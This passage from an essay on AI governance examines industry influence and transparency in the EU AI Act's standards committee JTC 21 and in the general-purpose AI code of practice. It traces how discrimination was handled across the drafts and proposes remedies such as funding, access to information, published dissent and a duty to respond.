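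The European Commission has given two answers to this count. In a written reply that the group quotes, it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a March 2025 questionnaire by the committee's own task group had found the opposite, with civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together making up more than half.

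The two counts may differ mainly over consultants. If the 24 consultants described themselves as independents in the questionnaire, the corporate share would be 54 of 143, or 38%, and the other categories would add up to 62%. This is only a guess, because the results are on a platform that outsiders can't open. Even a complete list of names would not settle the question, because consultants don't have to declare which clients are paying them.

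It is also hard to tell from a headcount who writes the text. National delegations hold the votes, and a multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager. An official on one national committee estimated that about 20 people there follow the work and at most five write. Consumer, trade-union, environmental and small-business organisations have a legal right to take part, but no vote.

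Much of the text also existed before the committee met. More than a third of the committee's draft standards closely resembled ones from the international bodies ISO and IEC, where industry is even more dominant and the European organisations that represent consumers and workers have no automatic right to attend.

For bias, what a standard requires may matter more than who sits on the committee. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, said that standards tend to specify a process rather than an outcome. Under such a standard, the depot's tool could pass every required bias check and still shortlist women at 0.70 times the men's rate. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, the mathematician James Davenport, who convenes one of the working groups, outlined a draft standard on bias. It had sections on reducing bias in raw data and in annotations, but the section on measuring bias carried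 the note "help welcomed".

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025 about the secrecy. In a letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho raised the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and composition. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, since the Commission monitors the work and reviews each standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, and made several suggestions.

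### Discrimination in the code of practice

General-purpose models have separate rules under the AI Act. While standards for them are pending, a voluntary code of practice shows companies how to comply. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment. The code requires the makers of the most advanced models to assess "systemic" risks, and the drafts changed repeatedly on whether these included discrimination.

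| Version | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks on the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | An additional risk "for consideration" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On an optional list, under fundamental rights |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not named, but fundamental rights count as a potential systemic risk |

The drafters explained the third version by saying that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, dealt better with the optional risks. The European Commission presented that version as an improvement based on feedback on the second draft.

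The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which had also quit the Washington talks, answered the drafters' argument law by law. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights cover finished systems, not the models inside them. The rules on online platforms require risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If the logistics company built its hiring tool on a language model, it would have to deal with the model's bias, but the third draft did not require the model's maker to tell the company how the maker had checked its training data for bias.

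The drafters and CDT also disagreed about what "systemic" means. The drafters counted only risks that arise from a model's most advanced capabilities, whereas bias is an old problem that small models have too. CDT cited research on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that result holds generally, this kind of bias grows with capability and would meet even the drafters' narrow definition.

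Civil-society groups also objected to the downgrading of fundamental rights in a joint letter to the responsible commissioner (CDT, *Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025). However, the consumer organisation BEUC, in *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), welcomed the chairs' openness and thanked them for a workshop with civil society.

Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, compared all four versions of the code for the European Policy Centre, a think tank. They welcome the return of fundamental rights in the final code but want a later revision to name discrimination. The protests probably contributed to that return, although industry and the US government were lobbying at the same time and the final text also dropped protection for whistleblowers. Torchio and Goodger call the process mostly inclusive, but report that experts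 in the working groups saw a marked loss of transparency from around the third draft, when the argument over fundamental rights was at its height.

### Five kinds of failure

Each of these processes had several weaknesses, but some show a particular failure more clearly than others.

| Failure | Clearest case | Also present in |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the facts | New York: no list of the systems in use | JTC 21: outsiders can't see minutes or members' affiliations |
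| Unequal resources | JTC 21: multinationals in many national bodies | Code of practice: special workshops for model makers |
| Consensus that works as a veto | Washington: no agreement on permission | Partnership on AI: no position on face recognition |
| Core questions settled beforehand | JTC 21: texts from ISO and IEC | New York: an attempt that members stopped |
| Advice that nobody must answer | Partnership on AI: no systematic replies from companies | Washington: purely voluntary recommendations |

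In New York, a foundation supplied "proposed language and policy documents for the Task Force to ratify", according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019). Task Force members objected, and the relationship ended.

Requiring consensus gives more power to the side that prefers no action, even though any side can refuse to agree. In the Washington talks, the companies didn't want a permission rule, and they prevented one by refusing to agree. When the advocates refused, the talks continued without them.

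A credible threat of legislation can change this. Suppose having no rule is worth 10 to the companies, a permission rule is worth 6, and a strict law would be worth 2. If refusing to agree leads to the strict law with probability q, refusing is worth

10(1 − q) + 2q = 10 − 8q.

The companies should accept the permission rule once this falls below 6, which happens when q is above 50%. When no law is expected, q is close to zero and further meetings won't help. This calculation puts Grant's complaint about incentives into numbers. It may also explain why the European processes, which are backed by a law, gave civil society somewhat more leverage.

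### A rule that changed

The best defence of these bodies comes from the same European standards committee that critics accuse of corporate dominance. US technology companies wanted the committee to adopt an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as the AI Act's requirement for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the committee's editor for the topic.

Other experts on the committee objected. ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed the harm of a biased hiring tool against what one expert called its own "opportunity and profit". The expert said nobody had challenged the definition in the international committee. The European committee decided to go through the text line by line, keeping what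 suited the Act and departing from the rest. The Commission separately ruled the standard unsuitable for this purpose.

This is a real change to a rule that matters for bias, and participants who understood both the standard and the law helped bring it about. But they had two advantages that the advocates in Washington lacked. They could point to a statute that defined risk differently, and the Commission could refuse to approve a standard that ignored it. The dispute also delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and the EU later cited late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. People harmed by biased systems in the meantime are among those who lose out from the delay.

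The Commission also defends the companies' prominent role, arguing that they have the expertise to turn legal requirements into technical ones and are the standards' main users. It declined to apply the strict conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who sells AI systems. That is a reasonable objection to banning companies, but it doesn't justify letting consultants hide their clients.

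### Funding, access, dissent and the duty to respond

Funding has helped civil society attend standards meetings. The EU gives the four organisations with a legal right to participate a total of about €4.2 million a year for all standards work, including AI. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the small-business organisation leads the group responsible for risk and quality management. But the trade unions' share is only €366,000, and their representative describes combining feedback with active participation as a full-time job. More money would pay for more representatives, but it would not give them a vote or a seat at ISO.

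A right to information would address New York's problem more directly, provided that the law establishing the body includes it. Otherwise, members depend on agencies' goodwill to get facts. The right also has to apply while a standard is being drafted, when it is easiest to change. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have access to approved standards that form part of EU law, but the Commission argues that this does not extend to drafts and minutes.

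Publishing dissent takes few resources and makes participation-washing harder. Outsiders know what was in dispute because of the Washington walkout, the New York shadow report and Access Now's letter. None of them stopped the process or won the change the dissenters wanted. Dissent is harder to publish where confidentiality rules are strict. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants are not to reveal who said what without consent, and one member told Corporate Europe Observatory that he or she could not even discuss who was on the committee.

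CEN and CENELEC already have a weak duty to respond to comments. Before they adopt a standard, they hold a public enquiry in which any interested party in a member country can comment, and experts then meet to resolve the comments. The European trade unions' *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) reports that a new calendar puts strict time limits on this stage. If a working group received 1,000 comments and had 40 hours of meetings, it would have less than two and a half minutes for each comment.

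Requiring a body to give reasons can still help, because outsiders can check them. When the drafters of the code of practice wrote that other laws dealt with discrimination, CDT could check each of those laws and show where it fell short. Access Now could not do the same at the Partnership on AI, because the companies there did not have to explain why they rejected its advice. A duty to respond would be more useful against bias if the response had to include figures, such as a tool's selection rates for each group, since a company can explain why its tool is fair without measuring whether it is.
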